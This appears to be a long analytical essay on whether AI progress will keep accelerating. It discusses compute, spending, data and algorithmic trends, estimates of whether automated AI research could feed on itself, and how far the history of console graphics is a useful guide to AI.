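| 1.7-fold | 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | 11 | 5.7 months |
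| None | 1.49-fold | 5.8 years | 9 | 7 months |

The last two columns are rough estimates based on two sources. Ho and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in compute adds about 9 ECI points, and that better algorithms add about 7 points a year. Epoch AI's rule is that a five-point gain doubles the time horizon. The estimate in the top row is close to the 14 points a year that the best models have gained. By this calculation, a freeze in spending would slow progress by about a third. The true slowdown would probably be larger, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms.

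Hardware might also improve more slowly than the table assumes. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a historical rate of improvement of about 30% a year. At that rate and with constant spending, a tenfold increase in compute would take almost nine years.

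Higher spending pays for more chips and for using them longer. Epoch AI estimates that since 2018, the speed of the chips in large training runs has grown by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips by 1.69 and the length of the runs by 1.53. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in compute, and run length will be the first of the three to stop growing. At this rate, three-month runs would become year-long runs in a little over three years. A competitor could then start later, with better chips and methods, and still finish first.

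If training runs stopped getting longer, the growth in compute that Epoch AI measured in this analysis would fall from 4.2-fold to about 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI thinks this could happen after 2027, although developers could compensate by building larger clusters of chips faster or by spreading a run across several clusters.

### Money, power and memory

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Epoch AI's current figure is 3.5-fold. At that rate, if the largest run costs $1 billion today, the largest in five years would cost about $525 billion. Global spending on AI chips and data centres is now approaching $1 trillion a year.

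The leading developers have increased their computing power faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the operating stock at the end of that year. If they held 20% and kept quadrupling their computing power each year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% of it within five years.

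After that, the two companies could grow only as fast as total chip production. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, even if chips improve. If spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, or roughly 8% of the world's present economic output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

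If spending grew more slowly, growth in computing power would slow gradually. Suppose annual spending stopped rising after a year in which the world's stock of computing power had tripled. If performance per dollar kept rising 1.49-fold a year and no chips wore out, the stock would still double the next year and grow 1.7-fold the year after. Growth would then settle towards 1.5-fold a year.

Investors' willingness to pay also depends on returns. Constantin quotes the Stanford panel's verdict that "AI is not yet paying its way". But the leading developers' revenue has grown very fast, with Anthropic's annualized revenue rising from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* says a leading model costs billions of dollars, which only five companies have been able to afford, and judges that three of the five are getting little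 success for their money.

Companies can raise money faster than they can add electric power, because a one-gigawatt data centre, which uses about as much power as a million American homes, takes around two years to build. Projects already under way will therefore largely determine companies' capacity at the end of 2028. OpenAI's data centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, or about threefold a year. The company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, growth will have slowed to 2.5-fold a year.

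The largest data centres are growing more slowly than training runs. The largest known one, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that Epoch AI uses as a unit. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028, an increase over Colossus 2 of about 2.2-fold a year. Training runs that grow fivefold a year would soon have to use several sites or a much larger share of one. Local opposition could also delay new construction. In November, American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Constantin.

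Memory matters most when models are in use. An agent working on a long task repeatedly rereads the text it has already processed, so the chip must be able to hold that text in memory and read it quickly. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news article, describes an Epoch AI index that measures how many such agents a chip can serve at once. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the total capacity of all AI chips ever sold grew 4.6-fold on this index, but their total peak arithmetic speed grew only 2.6-fold.

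Much of that difference comes from one hardware change. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia's GB300 serves eight times as many agents as the older H200, while the coming VR200 will serve only 2.2 times as many as the GB300. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier. That is less than 4.6, so growth in the total should slow. The index measures theoretical capacity, and in a test with the Kimi K3 model, the GB300 handled only about half the predicted load.

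The supply of AI chips was already tight in the spring, and by May hourly rental prices had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Epoch AI still expects the main trends in compute, power and investment to continue through 2030. In a more cautious analysis of the leading developers, it expects either slower compute growth or a few companies dominating the industry within several years.

### Text and its substitutes

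AI companies began with a large unused stock of digital text, which Second Thoughts compares to the computers and telephone lines that already existed when the World Wide Web appeared. Chip factories can expand, and the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, but the supply of good human writing grows far more slowly.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the public stock of human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The figure excludes text too poor for training and allows for using good text more than once. They compared it with the growth of training sets and projected that developers would use the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032.

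The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a similar date. Under it, 300 trillion tokens is the optimal amount of text for a training run of about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The largest run known to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would be 80 times larger in 2.7 years, reaching that size in early 2028. The date would be later if developers put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, which needs little new text. It would be earlier if they trained small models on more text than the formula recommends, as they often do to make a model cheaper to run.

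Reaching this limit may matter less than it seems. With 300 trillion tokens, the formula's term for limited data is only about 0.01, so more text could reduce the average loss by at most that amount. But this estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments behind the formula, and average loss is a poor guide to rare knowledge and difficult reasoning.

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a 12-person panel chaired by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, argues that scaling is meeting its limits. According to *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), the panel attributes the main advances of the past five years to growing compute and data, and thinks limits on both are pushing research towards reasoning and inference compute. But it also calls the pace of those years unprecedented and expects the next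 five to be just as surprising if that pace continues.

Much of this change of method has already happened with reasoning models, and it sped up progress. The panel's argument about compute is about its cost, and growth in training compute has not yet slowed noticeably. The panel's warning is stronger for the years after 2027, when several of the limits on money and construction are likely to start holding back growth.

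Synthetic data, text that AI models write for training other models, is one substitute for human writing. The best-known evidence against using it is a 2024 study in which Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on the previous model's output. The later models lost the rarer parts of the original material and eventually produced nonsense. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that this collapse happens when synthetic text replaces human text. When they kept the human text and added synthetic text to it, the models did not collapse. Developers can avoid collapse in the same way, but that doesn't show that synthetic text can teach a model as much as new human text would.

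Reinforcement learning, in which models learn from their own attempts, is a better-tested substitute. Naam lists chess, Go, formal mathematics and parts of programming as fields in which machines can generate unlimited training material and check it almost perfectly. He expects superhuman ability in such fields and says it already exists in some. The same reasoning suggests slower progress where checking requires human judgement or a physical experiment. Gains from reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems also level off, as Khatri and colleagues' experiments showed, so developers have to keep producing harder tasks.

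### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency differ widely because researchers measure different things. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collects several. The table adds the estimate by Ho and colleagues and a newer one based on prices.

| Measure | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
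| Training image-recognition systems, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7-fold |
| Pretraining language models, 2012–2023 | 8 months (5–14) | 2.8-fold (1.8–5.3) |
| Eth and Davidson's overall figure for language models | 6 months | 4-fold |
| Ho and colleagues' estimate | 4.6 months | 6-fold (1–50) |
| Price of a fixed score on a science test | 3.2 months | 13-fold |

Eth and Davidson chose a doubling time of six months as a compromise between two estimates. The eight-month estimate is too long because it leaves out improvements made after pretraining, such as better prompting and fine-tuning. The estimate of about four months, which is based on the falling cost of running models, is probably too short because cheaper hardware and lower profit margins also reduce that cost.

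The price estimate in the last row has the same problem. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* explains that Epoch AI tracked the cost of answering a question on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, with a model that scores at least 81.25%. If cheaper chips account for a factor of 1.5 a year, the remaining factor of about nine comes from algorithms, competition between sellers and other causes. A single test can also make progress look faster than it is if developers train small models to do well on it.

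Some algorithms are much more useful in large training runs than in small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each token. It might save 10% of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but make a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. Researchers who compare old and new methods at the larger size would credit the algorithm with the whole fourfold gain, although most of it depended on having more compute.

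The two sources of progress are then hard to separate. If the growth in compute slowed, the measured growth in algorithmic efficiency would slow too, and the bottom row of the spending table would be too optimistic. Some gains, however, come without large runs. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, volunteers have made training 33 times faster since May 2024. The model's size and the hardware changed little, so almost all of the speedup came from better methods. But a contest with one fixed target rewards adjustments that may not help with other models.

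### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Research effort has so far grown mainly because companies hired more people and bought more compute for experiments. If AI systems could do all the research, better software would also increase research effort. An algorithm that halved the compute needed to run an AI researcher would let the same chips run twice as many. These researchers would find further improvements, but each would probably be harder to find than the last.

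Whether the process accelerates depends on the ratio

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort.

Here r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If efficiency quadruples, for example, r is 2. With a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

Suppose r is 1.5. Each doubling of efficiency takes 1.59 times as much work as the one before (2^(1/1.5)). But twice as many AI researchers are available to do it, so it takes only 1.59/2, or 0.79, times as long. If r is 0.75, each doubling takes 2.52 times as much work and 1.26 times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes six months in both cases.

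| Months needed for each doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.5 | 6 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3 | 2.4 | 20 |
| r = 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| r = 0.75 | 6 | 7.6 | 9.5 | 12 | 15.1 | 50 |

With r at 1.5, growth is hyperbolic and would become infinite after about 29 months, so something outside the model would have to slow it before then. With r at 0.75, software still improves 32-fold in a little over four years, but the rate of improvement keeps falling. Full automation of AI research is therefore not enough by itself to cause runaway acceleration.

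### Estimates of the feedback

Eth and Davidson conclude that r is probably above 1. They estimate that software efficiency doubles about every six months, so r exceeds 1 if research effort takes longer than six months to double. They measure effort by the number of human researchers in the field, which they find has taken longer than that to double.

Their result depends on measuring research effort by the number of researchers, without counting the compute they use for experiments. OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold a year, the same rate Forethought estimates for software efficiency. If research effort grew in proportion to computing power, r would be 1. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and that training a new generation of models can take months. They reply that more efficient algorithms also reduce the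 compute and time needed for experiments and training runs, so both could keep speeding up.

Algorithms that need large training runs weaken this reply, because compute would hardly grow during a rapid software-only acceleration. Davidson accepts that these algorithms make r look higher than it would be during such an acceleration, but he thinks the effect is small if companies measure their progress every few months. In his hypothetical example, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in one year and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the next. The second model would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP with the old algorithms, so the new ones seem 3.3 times as efficient. At the first year's scale, they are only 2.5 times as efficient.

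On a logarithmic scale, the correction lowers the growth of efficiency by about a quarter, and r falls by the same proportion. An r of 1.5 would become 1.14 and still allow acceleration, but an r of 1.2 would become 0.91, which is too low. The correction is small in most respects, but it could determine whether progress accelerates if r is close to 1. Davidson's numbers are illustrative, and he asks AI companies to publish the data needed to calculate the real correction.

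By contrast, Naam estimates in a September post that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If that is read as a value of r, r would be between 0.1 and 0.2, and each doubling of software efficiency would take at least 16 times as long as the last. He bases his estimate partly on data from inside the companies. Even on research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models completed only 86% without help, and Anthropic reported no AI research tasks that its models had completed fully autonomously.

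Another of Naam's figures suggests very weak returns to AI labour. Token use per OpenAI researcher rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each ran rose only 1.6-fold. If the number of experiments follows a power law in token use, the exponent is about 0.1, and doubling the experiments would take about a thousand times as many tokens. The number of experiments is a poor measure of discoveries, though, and a shortage of compute could have limited it. Researchers may also have used the extra tokens to choose better experiments or write more reliable code.

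The disagreement is largely about how much is gained by having more researchers work in parallel. Naam says Eth and Davidson's illustrative model assumes that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues makes an even stronger assumption, that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Naam argues from experiments with teams of AI agents that returns are logarithmic or weaker for solving harder problems, though more agents can solve many easier problems faster.

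Whether r is above or below the threshold can depend on this assumption. For example, r might be 1.5 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery. If output instead grows with the square root of their number, doubling them makes discovery only 1.4 times as fast, and r falls to 0.75. On Chan and colleagues' assumption, r rises to about 2.1. With logarithmic returns, r would keep falling as the number of agents grew, and no acceleration could last.

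OpenAI recently used around 10,000 agents at once for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. Naam points out that we can't tell how much the additional agents contributed, because nobody has reported how far a hundred or a thousand would have got. He also concedes that there are few experiments with large teams, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that his own estimate could be wrong.

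METR has tried to compare human and AI labour by what each achieves for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget and the person is cheaper above it. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun and let each spend up to $10,000 per run. People had needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed.

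The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, compared with about $250,000 for all the human work on the project. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. Their returns fell quickly as they spent more, which supports Naam's view of AI working alone. But the test used models that newer ones have since surpassed, covered only one heavily optimised task, and left out people working with AI.

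The next table compares the estimates of the feedback loop.

| Source | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Software efficiency compared with the number of researchers | r probably above 1 |
| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | Assumed returns to research labour | Doubling labour speeds up progress 2.6-fold |
| Naam, September 2026 | Company data on research work and returns to resources | Loop five to ten times too weak |
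| Naam, on parallel agents | Experiments with teams of agents | Logarithmic or weaker returns on hard problems |
| Davidson, November 2026 | Reasoning with invented numbers | r slightly lower than it appears |

Eth and Davidson base their estimates on long records of human researchers whose compute kept growing. Naam's estimates describe AI labour more directly, but they cover a short period and models that still need a lot of help. Neither kind of evidence comes from the situation in question, in which AI does all the research with a fixed stock of chips.

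METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed doesn't distinguish between them. Adding AI labour can produce a one-time increase in pace even if r is well below 1, and Anthropic's compute was growing throughout. A better test would be whether each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the last at a company whose compute has stopped growing.

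## How far console graphics are a guide to AI

Video game consoles are a familiar example of exponential growth in computing power, and people use them to argue for opposite conclusions about AI. Optimists recall that the first 3D games looked crude and that each new console brought a leap, so they expect today's AI to soon look just as crude beside its successors. Sceptics note that games on recent consoles are hard to tell from the previous generation's, and they expect the jumps between AI models to shrink in the same way. Computing power can keep growing after the visible gains have become small, as it has in consoles. But those gains shrank largely because of the limits of human eyesight and household budgets, which don't apply to AI in the same way.

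### Two readings of the same history

The comparison appears mainly in newsletters, forums and comment threads. Push to Talk's *A Divisive Question*, a newsletter post for the games industry, comes close to the optimistic version of it, tracing the exponential improvement of microchips through the Nintendo consoles of the 1980s and 1990s and asking whether AI will improve in the same way. The post concludes that AI models will almost certainly become cheaper and more efficient, but that it isn't obvious they will become exponentially smarter. One reader thought logarithmic progress more likely, because Google had got 80% of the way to a self-driving car by 2018 and only 90% of the way seven years later.

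Elon Musk made a bolder extrapolation from games in 2016, though he used it to argue that we probably live in a computer simulation, not that AI would improve. According to the news report *Elon Musk: The chance we are not living in a computer simulation is 'one in billions'*, he said that games had gone in 40 years from Pong's two rectangles and a dot to photorealistic 3D worlds shared by millions of players. He argued that, given "any rate of improvement at all", games would become indistinguishable from reality.

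Games could improve with every console and still never look real, if the improvements keep shrinking. Suppose one console adds 1 point of realism, the next adds half a point, the next a quarter, and so on. The total never reaches 2 points, so if matching reality takes 3, games will never match it.

The sceptical version began as a complaint about games. In *Better Graphics, Diminishing Returns*, Juul (2008) asked whether graphics had reached diminishing returns and distinguished three meanings of the phrase. A bigger graphics budget might not raise sales to match, the pictures might already look good enough, or extra detail might make human figures look worse, because people find an almost lifelike face unsettling.

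The complaint was still popular in August 2025, when someone posted an image from the new Battlefield 6 on X and asked whether games had "looked like this for 10 years now". The post had more than 15 million views within four days, according to Creative Bloq (2025).

OpenAI released GPT-5 the same week. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the model to the first iPhone with a Retina display, as Field (2025) reports in *GPT-5 failed the hype test*. He meant it as praise, but Apple chose the name "Retina" for a screen whose pixels are too small to see at a normal distance. Shrinking them further brings little visible benefit, and sceptics make the same point about improvements in console graphics.

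### From the first PlayStation to the PS5 Pro

Sony's PlayStation line covers the whole era of 3D console games. In the table, a teraflop is a trillion arithmetic operations per second. The resolutions are typical values, and many games used fewer pixels. The last column gives one player's ratings, from 0 to 10, of how much the look of games in general improved over each period.

| Console | First release | Peak teraflops | Typical resolution | Pixels | Visible improvement (period) |
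|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation | 1994 | – | 320 × 240 | 0.08 million | 8 (1992–1997) |
| PS2 | 2000 | – | 640 × 480 | 0.3 million | 7 (1997–2002) |
| PS3 | 2006 | – | 1280 × 720 | 0.9 million | 8 (2002–2007) |
| PS4 | 2013 | 1.84 | 1920 × 1080 | 2.1 million | 8 (2012–2017) |
| PS5 | 2020 | 10.28 | up to 3840 × 2160 (4K) | 8.3 million | 1 (2017–2022) |
| PS5 Pro | 2024 | 16.7 | 4K, often by upscaling | 8.3 million | 3 (2022–2025) |

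The teraflop figures come from Engadget's *Sony details PlayStation 4 specs* (2013), Gematsu's *PS5 technical specifications announced [Update 2]* (2020) and Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 Pro specifications thoroughly explained*. The older consoles have no comparable figures. The first PlayStation did its 3D geometry in whole-number arithmetic, which a teraflop count leaves out. Sony's advertised figure for the PS3, 2 teraflops, is higher than the PS4's because it includes circuits that could do only one fixed job.

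Even recent counts can mislead. Before the PS5 Pro came out, a leaker misunderstood the chip's design and reported 33.5 teraflops, twice the true value. Mark Cerny, the lead architect of the PS5, calls this "FLOPflation". He had warned earlier that operations on the PS4 and PS5 can't be compared directly, according to todaygamingnews4u's *PS5 Specs Revealed* (2020). A newer chip can often do more useful work with the same number of operations.

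With that caution, the next table compares the growth of console hardware with that of AI training compute, which Epoch AI estimates grows fivefold a year.

| Quantity | Total growth | Years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed, PS4 to PS5 | 5.6-fold | 7 | 28% |
| Memory bandwidth, PS4 to PS5 | 2.5-fold | 7 | 14% |
| Memory size, PS4 to PS5 | 2-fold | 7 | 10% |
| Arithmetic speed, PS5 to PS5 Pro | 1.6-fold | 4 | 13% |
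| AI training compute | 5-fold | 1 | 400% |

AI training compute grows as much in 13 months as console arithmetic did in the seven years between the PS4 and the PS5. At that pace, it would grow 78,000-fold in seven years. Console history is therefore little guide to what happens when computing power grows as fast as it has in AI.

*Discussing the pace at which 3D graphics have advanced (subjectively)* (Out of Plato's Cave, 2026) rates the visible improvement in each period. The ratings don't decline steadily. The periods in which the first four PlayStations came out score 8, 7, 8 and 8, and the period of the PS5 scores 1. Extrapolating from one console generation to the next would have worked well three times and then failed badly. It would have been just as easy to declare a plateau too early, because the five years from 2007 to 2012, between the PS3 and the PS4, score only 3, but the next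 five score 8.

These scores are one person's impressions, and they don't add up as measurements should. The blogger's yearly scores from 2018 to 2022 total 5, but the five years together get a 1. The blogger also thinks the PS5's first years suffered from the pandemic and from studios making games that still had to run on the PS4. Still, Sony's own marketing supports the low recent scores. The company had to zoom in on background details to show what the PS5 Pro could do, according to GamesRadar+'s *After the PS5 Pro's less dramatic changes*.

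### Why more computing power became harder to see

Consoles build 3D objects out of flat polygons, and a curved shape needs only so many before it looks smooth. Suppose that a game draws a round wheel as a polygon with n equal sides. The largest gap between the polygon and the true circle is

gap = r · (1 − cos(π/n)),

where r is the radius of the wheel. The table gives the gap for a wheel that is 400 pixels across on the screen.

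| Sides | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap (pixels) | 15 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

Doubling the number of sides in a polygon used to draw a wheel doubles the computer's work and cuts the gap between the polygon and a true circle to about a quarter. Going from 8 sides to 16 turns an obvious octagon into something close to a wheel, but going from 64 to 128 changes the outline by a fraction of a pixel.

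Resolution has a similar limit. A person with normal (20/20) vision can separate details about one sixtieth of a degree apart, so a picture looks fully sharp at roughly 60 pixels per degree. By this standard, a viewer of a 55-inch television (about 1.2 metres wide) can see an improvement from 720 lines to 1080 only within about 3.3 metres, and from 1080 lines to 4K only within about 2.2 metres. The PS5 can send a picture to 8K televisions, according to PlayStation Blog's *Unveiling New Details of PlayStation 5* (2020), but a viewer would have to sit within about 1.1 metres of a 55-inch screen to see more detail than 4K shows.

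These distances are only approximate, because some people have sharper eyes and flicker along fine edges can be visible even when single pixels aren't. They help to explain a disagreement that Creative Bloq reports. One person insisted that the improvement is plain to anyone who plays on a 4K monitor, but that videos of the same games don't show it. People sit much closer to a desk monitor than these distances, and online video usually loses fine detail.

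The move to 4K also used up most of the PS5's extra power. A 4K picture has four times as many pixels as a 1080p one, so if a game computes them all, a 5.6-fold increase in arithmetic leaves only 1.4 times as much for each pixel. The PS5 Pro's improvement is even smaller. Its graphics chip has 67% more compute units than the PS5's, and Sony promises up to 45% faster rendering (*Welcome PlayStation 5 Pro, the most visually impressive way to play games*, PlayStation Blog, 2024). A studio that used all of that speed for sharpness could draw up to 45% more pixels, or only about 20% more in each direction.

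Improvements in lighting are still visible, but they take a lot of computation. The usual method, rasterisation, projects polygons onto the screen and approximates their lighting with shortcuts. Ray tracing follows rays of light through the scene, which gives more accurate shadows and reflections. It often estimates a pixel's brightness from a random sample of rays, and the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Ten times as many rays reduce the graininess to 32% of its original level, and a hundred times as many reduce it to 10%. According to Digital Foundry (2024), Cerny thinks rasterisation is nearing its limits but sees a great deal of room for growth in ray tracing. The blog Out of Plato's Cave argues that in most games ray tracing has saved developers work without making the picture much better.

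Developers also have to make all the detail that a stronger console can display. In the forum thread *Diminishing returns with advancing 3d hardware?*, one participant blames slower progress partly on rising budgets, which make studios less willing to take risks, and partly on hardware that improves too little between generations. JPGames' *PlayStation-Erfinder überlegt, ob KI teure Konsolen bald überflüssig machen könnte* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Jason Ronald hopes to reduce production costs on the next Xbox by having neural networks generate part of the image.

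### What AI has in common with console graphics

The closest parallel is between ray tracing and pretraining, because the remaining error in both follows a power law. A tenfold increase in rays leaves 32% of the graininess in an image, while a tenfold increase in compute leaves 66% of a language model's reducible loss, according to the corrected Chinchilla formula. Returns therefore diminish more strongly in pretraining than in ray tracing.

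Developers in both fields have responded by changing their methods. The PS5 Pro uses a neural network called PSSR to turn a lower-resolution picture into a sharper one. A game that renders at 1080p and upscales to 4K computes only a quarter of the final pixels directly. According to Tom's Guide, Sony planned an improved version of PSSR for 2026 that runs on existing PS5 Pros, so the picture could improve without new hardware. The standard PS5 lacks the hardware to run PSSR. AI developers likewise use better algorithms to get more from a given amount of compute.

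A limit in one method is easily mistaken for a limit on the whole field. In a talk with the chip company AMD, Cerny said that "the current approach has reached its limit". GamesRadar+'s *PS6 release date speculation soars* makes clear that he was talking about how today's graphics chips handle ray tracing, where the same circuits have to trace the rays and shade the surfaces. He then described dedicated circuits for tracing, which so far exist only in simulation and which he hopes to put in a console within a few years. Many commentators made the same mistake with reports about pretraining in late 2024, when they took a slowdown in one method for the end of AI progress.

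People can stop noticing improvements in AI, as they do in games. Visitors to the website LMArena compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Wildeford argues in *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people* that these voters no longer have the skill to tell a good model from a great one. Daniel Litt, a professional mathematician who tests models, didn't find GPT-5 noticeably better for his work. Android Authority told ordinary users that they might struggle to see much improvement over GPT-4o, although OpenAI reported that GPT-5's answers were 45% less likely to contain a factual error.

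A user could easily miss an improvement of that size. Suppose 10% of the older model's answers contain an error and 5.5% of the newer one's do. In 20 answers from each, the user would see about two errors from the older model and one from the newer, a difference that chance often produces. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the user would have to check about 550 answers from each model and recognise the errors in them.

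A blind test would separate what people can see from what they expect to see. wordsonthings81's *Diminishing Returns* (2018) suggests one for games, in which people sort a mix of real photographs, film stills and pictures from racing games made about five years apart. If they can't put the games in order of age, the extra computing power is no longer improving visible quality. People could also try to sort answers from successive chatbot models, and LMArena comes close to testing this. But failing to tell the generations apart would mean something different for AI, because a system can improve in ways that matter a great deal to people who can't see the improvement.

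### Gains that matter without being visible

A game's graphics exist to be seen, so detail that nobody can see is nearly worthless. An AI system's work has other purposes, so improvements that people can't see can still be valuable. For example, a program that used to crash once a month becomes more valuable when the crashes stop, even if its code looks the same to its owner.

The usefulness of AI can grow even if each improvement seems smaller than the last, because many uses depend on the same few things, chiefly reliability and the correct handling of unusual cases. One modest improvement can make many of these uses possible at once. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, quotes a commentator named Simeon, who believes that each jump in raw ability from GPT-2 through GPT-5 was smaller than the one before, while the gain in usefulness grew each time.

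Simeon offers this as a theory and gives no measurements of usefulness. But the theory fits the arithmetic of long tasks, where a tiny gain in accuracy at each step lets a model finish much longer tasks.

Test scores show the same thing. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-3 solved none, GPT-4 solved 67% and GPT-5 solved 93.4%, according to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. The second gain was much smaller, at 26.4 percentage points, but it could not have exceeded 33. The failure rate fell from 33% to 6.6%, so a programmer who had to fix each failure would have a fifth as many to fix. Epoch AI finds dramatic gains for both GPT-4 and GPT-5 on benchmarks that were prominent when each model came out.

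### A known target and a fixed price

Realistic graphics have a target everyone can recognise, which is to look like a photograph or a film. According to the blog Out of Plato's Cave, the best games reached it between about 2016 and 2019, and further gains in realism have added little since. A few AI tasks have a similar limit. A transcript of a clear recording can't be better than correct, and a multiple-choice score can't exceed 100%. Research, engineering and business strategy have no known best result. Human ability doesn't set a limit for them either, since chess programs went far past the best human players.

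Even in graphics, the target depends on the task. A virtual reality headset that fills 100 degrees of a player's view would need about 6,000 pixels across for each eye to be fully sharp, compared with 3,840 on a 4K television. Some people in Creative Bloq's account expect the next advance to come from virtual reality, and others from better physics or from characters that behave more intelligently. Many games don't aim for realism at all. Games can therefore keep improving after one kind of picture quality levels off, just as AI can keep improving after a benchmark is saturated.

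Consoles also have to fit a household budget. The PS4 launched at $399 in the United States and the standard PS5 at $499, so most of the PS5's extra power came from better chips. Spending on the largest AI training runs, however, has grown about 3.5-fold a year, Epoch AI estimates. At that rate, a console priced at $399 in 2013 would have cost about $2.6 million by the PS5's launch in 2020.

This difference explains most of the gap between 28% and 400% annual growth. If AI developers stopped raising their budgets, training compute would grow by only about 49% a year, much closer to the pace of consoles. The comparison may therefore become more useful if AI spending levels off, although better algorithms would still add to progress.

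Console prices are less stable than they were. The PS5 Pro launched at $699.99 (Sony Interactive Entertainment, 2024). Each dollar bought only about 16% more arithmetic than it had with the PS5 four years earlier, although the Pro also has more storage. JPGames reports that market analysts now discuss $1,000 consoles, and that one expects players to turn to cheap computers and phones. Ken Kutaragi, who created the PlayStation, thinks that hardware has become far too expensive and that people may soon not need consoles. He now runs an AI entertainment company, so he has an interest in that outcome.

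AI is one cause of the higher prices. SlashGear's *7 Ways AI Is Ruining Gaming* reports that large memory modules cost four to five times as much as they did five years ago, and that Nvidia gives priority to data centre chips, which are more profitable than graphics cards. Consoles and AI now compete for the same factories, and AI, whose budget is growing faster, is getting priority. A slowdown in console hardware may therefore be partly a result of AI's growth, which makes it a poor guide to AI's future.

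### Release dates and feedback

Sony releases a new console "every seven or so years", Cerny said in a seminar on the PS5 Pro. Each console brings about seven years of progress in chips at once, and owners can compare it with the old one. AI companies release models every few months, so the typical step is small even when progress is fast. *How LLMs Keep on Getting Better* (2026), on the blog Probably Dance, describes the improvement of language models as the sum of advances in a hundred directions, including better data, more efficient designs, longer memory for text and the use of tools such as web search. Most of these advances are too small to notice as they happen. The blogger behind Out of Plato's Cave added five-year ratings to the yearly ones for the same reason.

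Games for personal computers are a fairer comparison in this respect, because their hardware improves continuously. They show that frequent releases don't prevent a plateau. In the same blogger's ratings, Crysis (2007) remained the best-looking game for about six years, and the top game of each year from 2008 to 2012 scores 0 for improvement. The Epoch Capabilities Index has had no such plateau since reasoning models appeared, and each new record has followed the last within months.

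AI systems also already do part of the research that produces their successors, which better graphics can't do for the next graphics chip. Games did speed up chip development by funding it. Breunig (2024), in *Why LLM Advancements Have Slowed*, notes that the graphics industry funded the processors on which researchers later trained AI. Push to Talk quotes Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who called games "our killer app" because they needed enormous computing power and sold in very large numbers. Sales of AI fund further development too, in addition to the research AI does itself. If AI's contribution to research grows, its progress could speed up in a way that console graphics never did.

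### No date and no ceiling

Console graphics are good evidence that computing power and the improvements people notice can follow different curves. They can't be used to predict when AI will level off, or at what height. Graphics could be compared with photographs, a visible target that AI lacks, and had a measurable limit in the human eye. Even so, observers could not date the slowdown. Juul raised the question of diminishing returns in 2008, at the start of five slow years. The next five years brought one of the largest improvements in the blogger's ratings, and the long slowdown began only around 2017.

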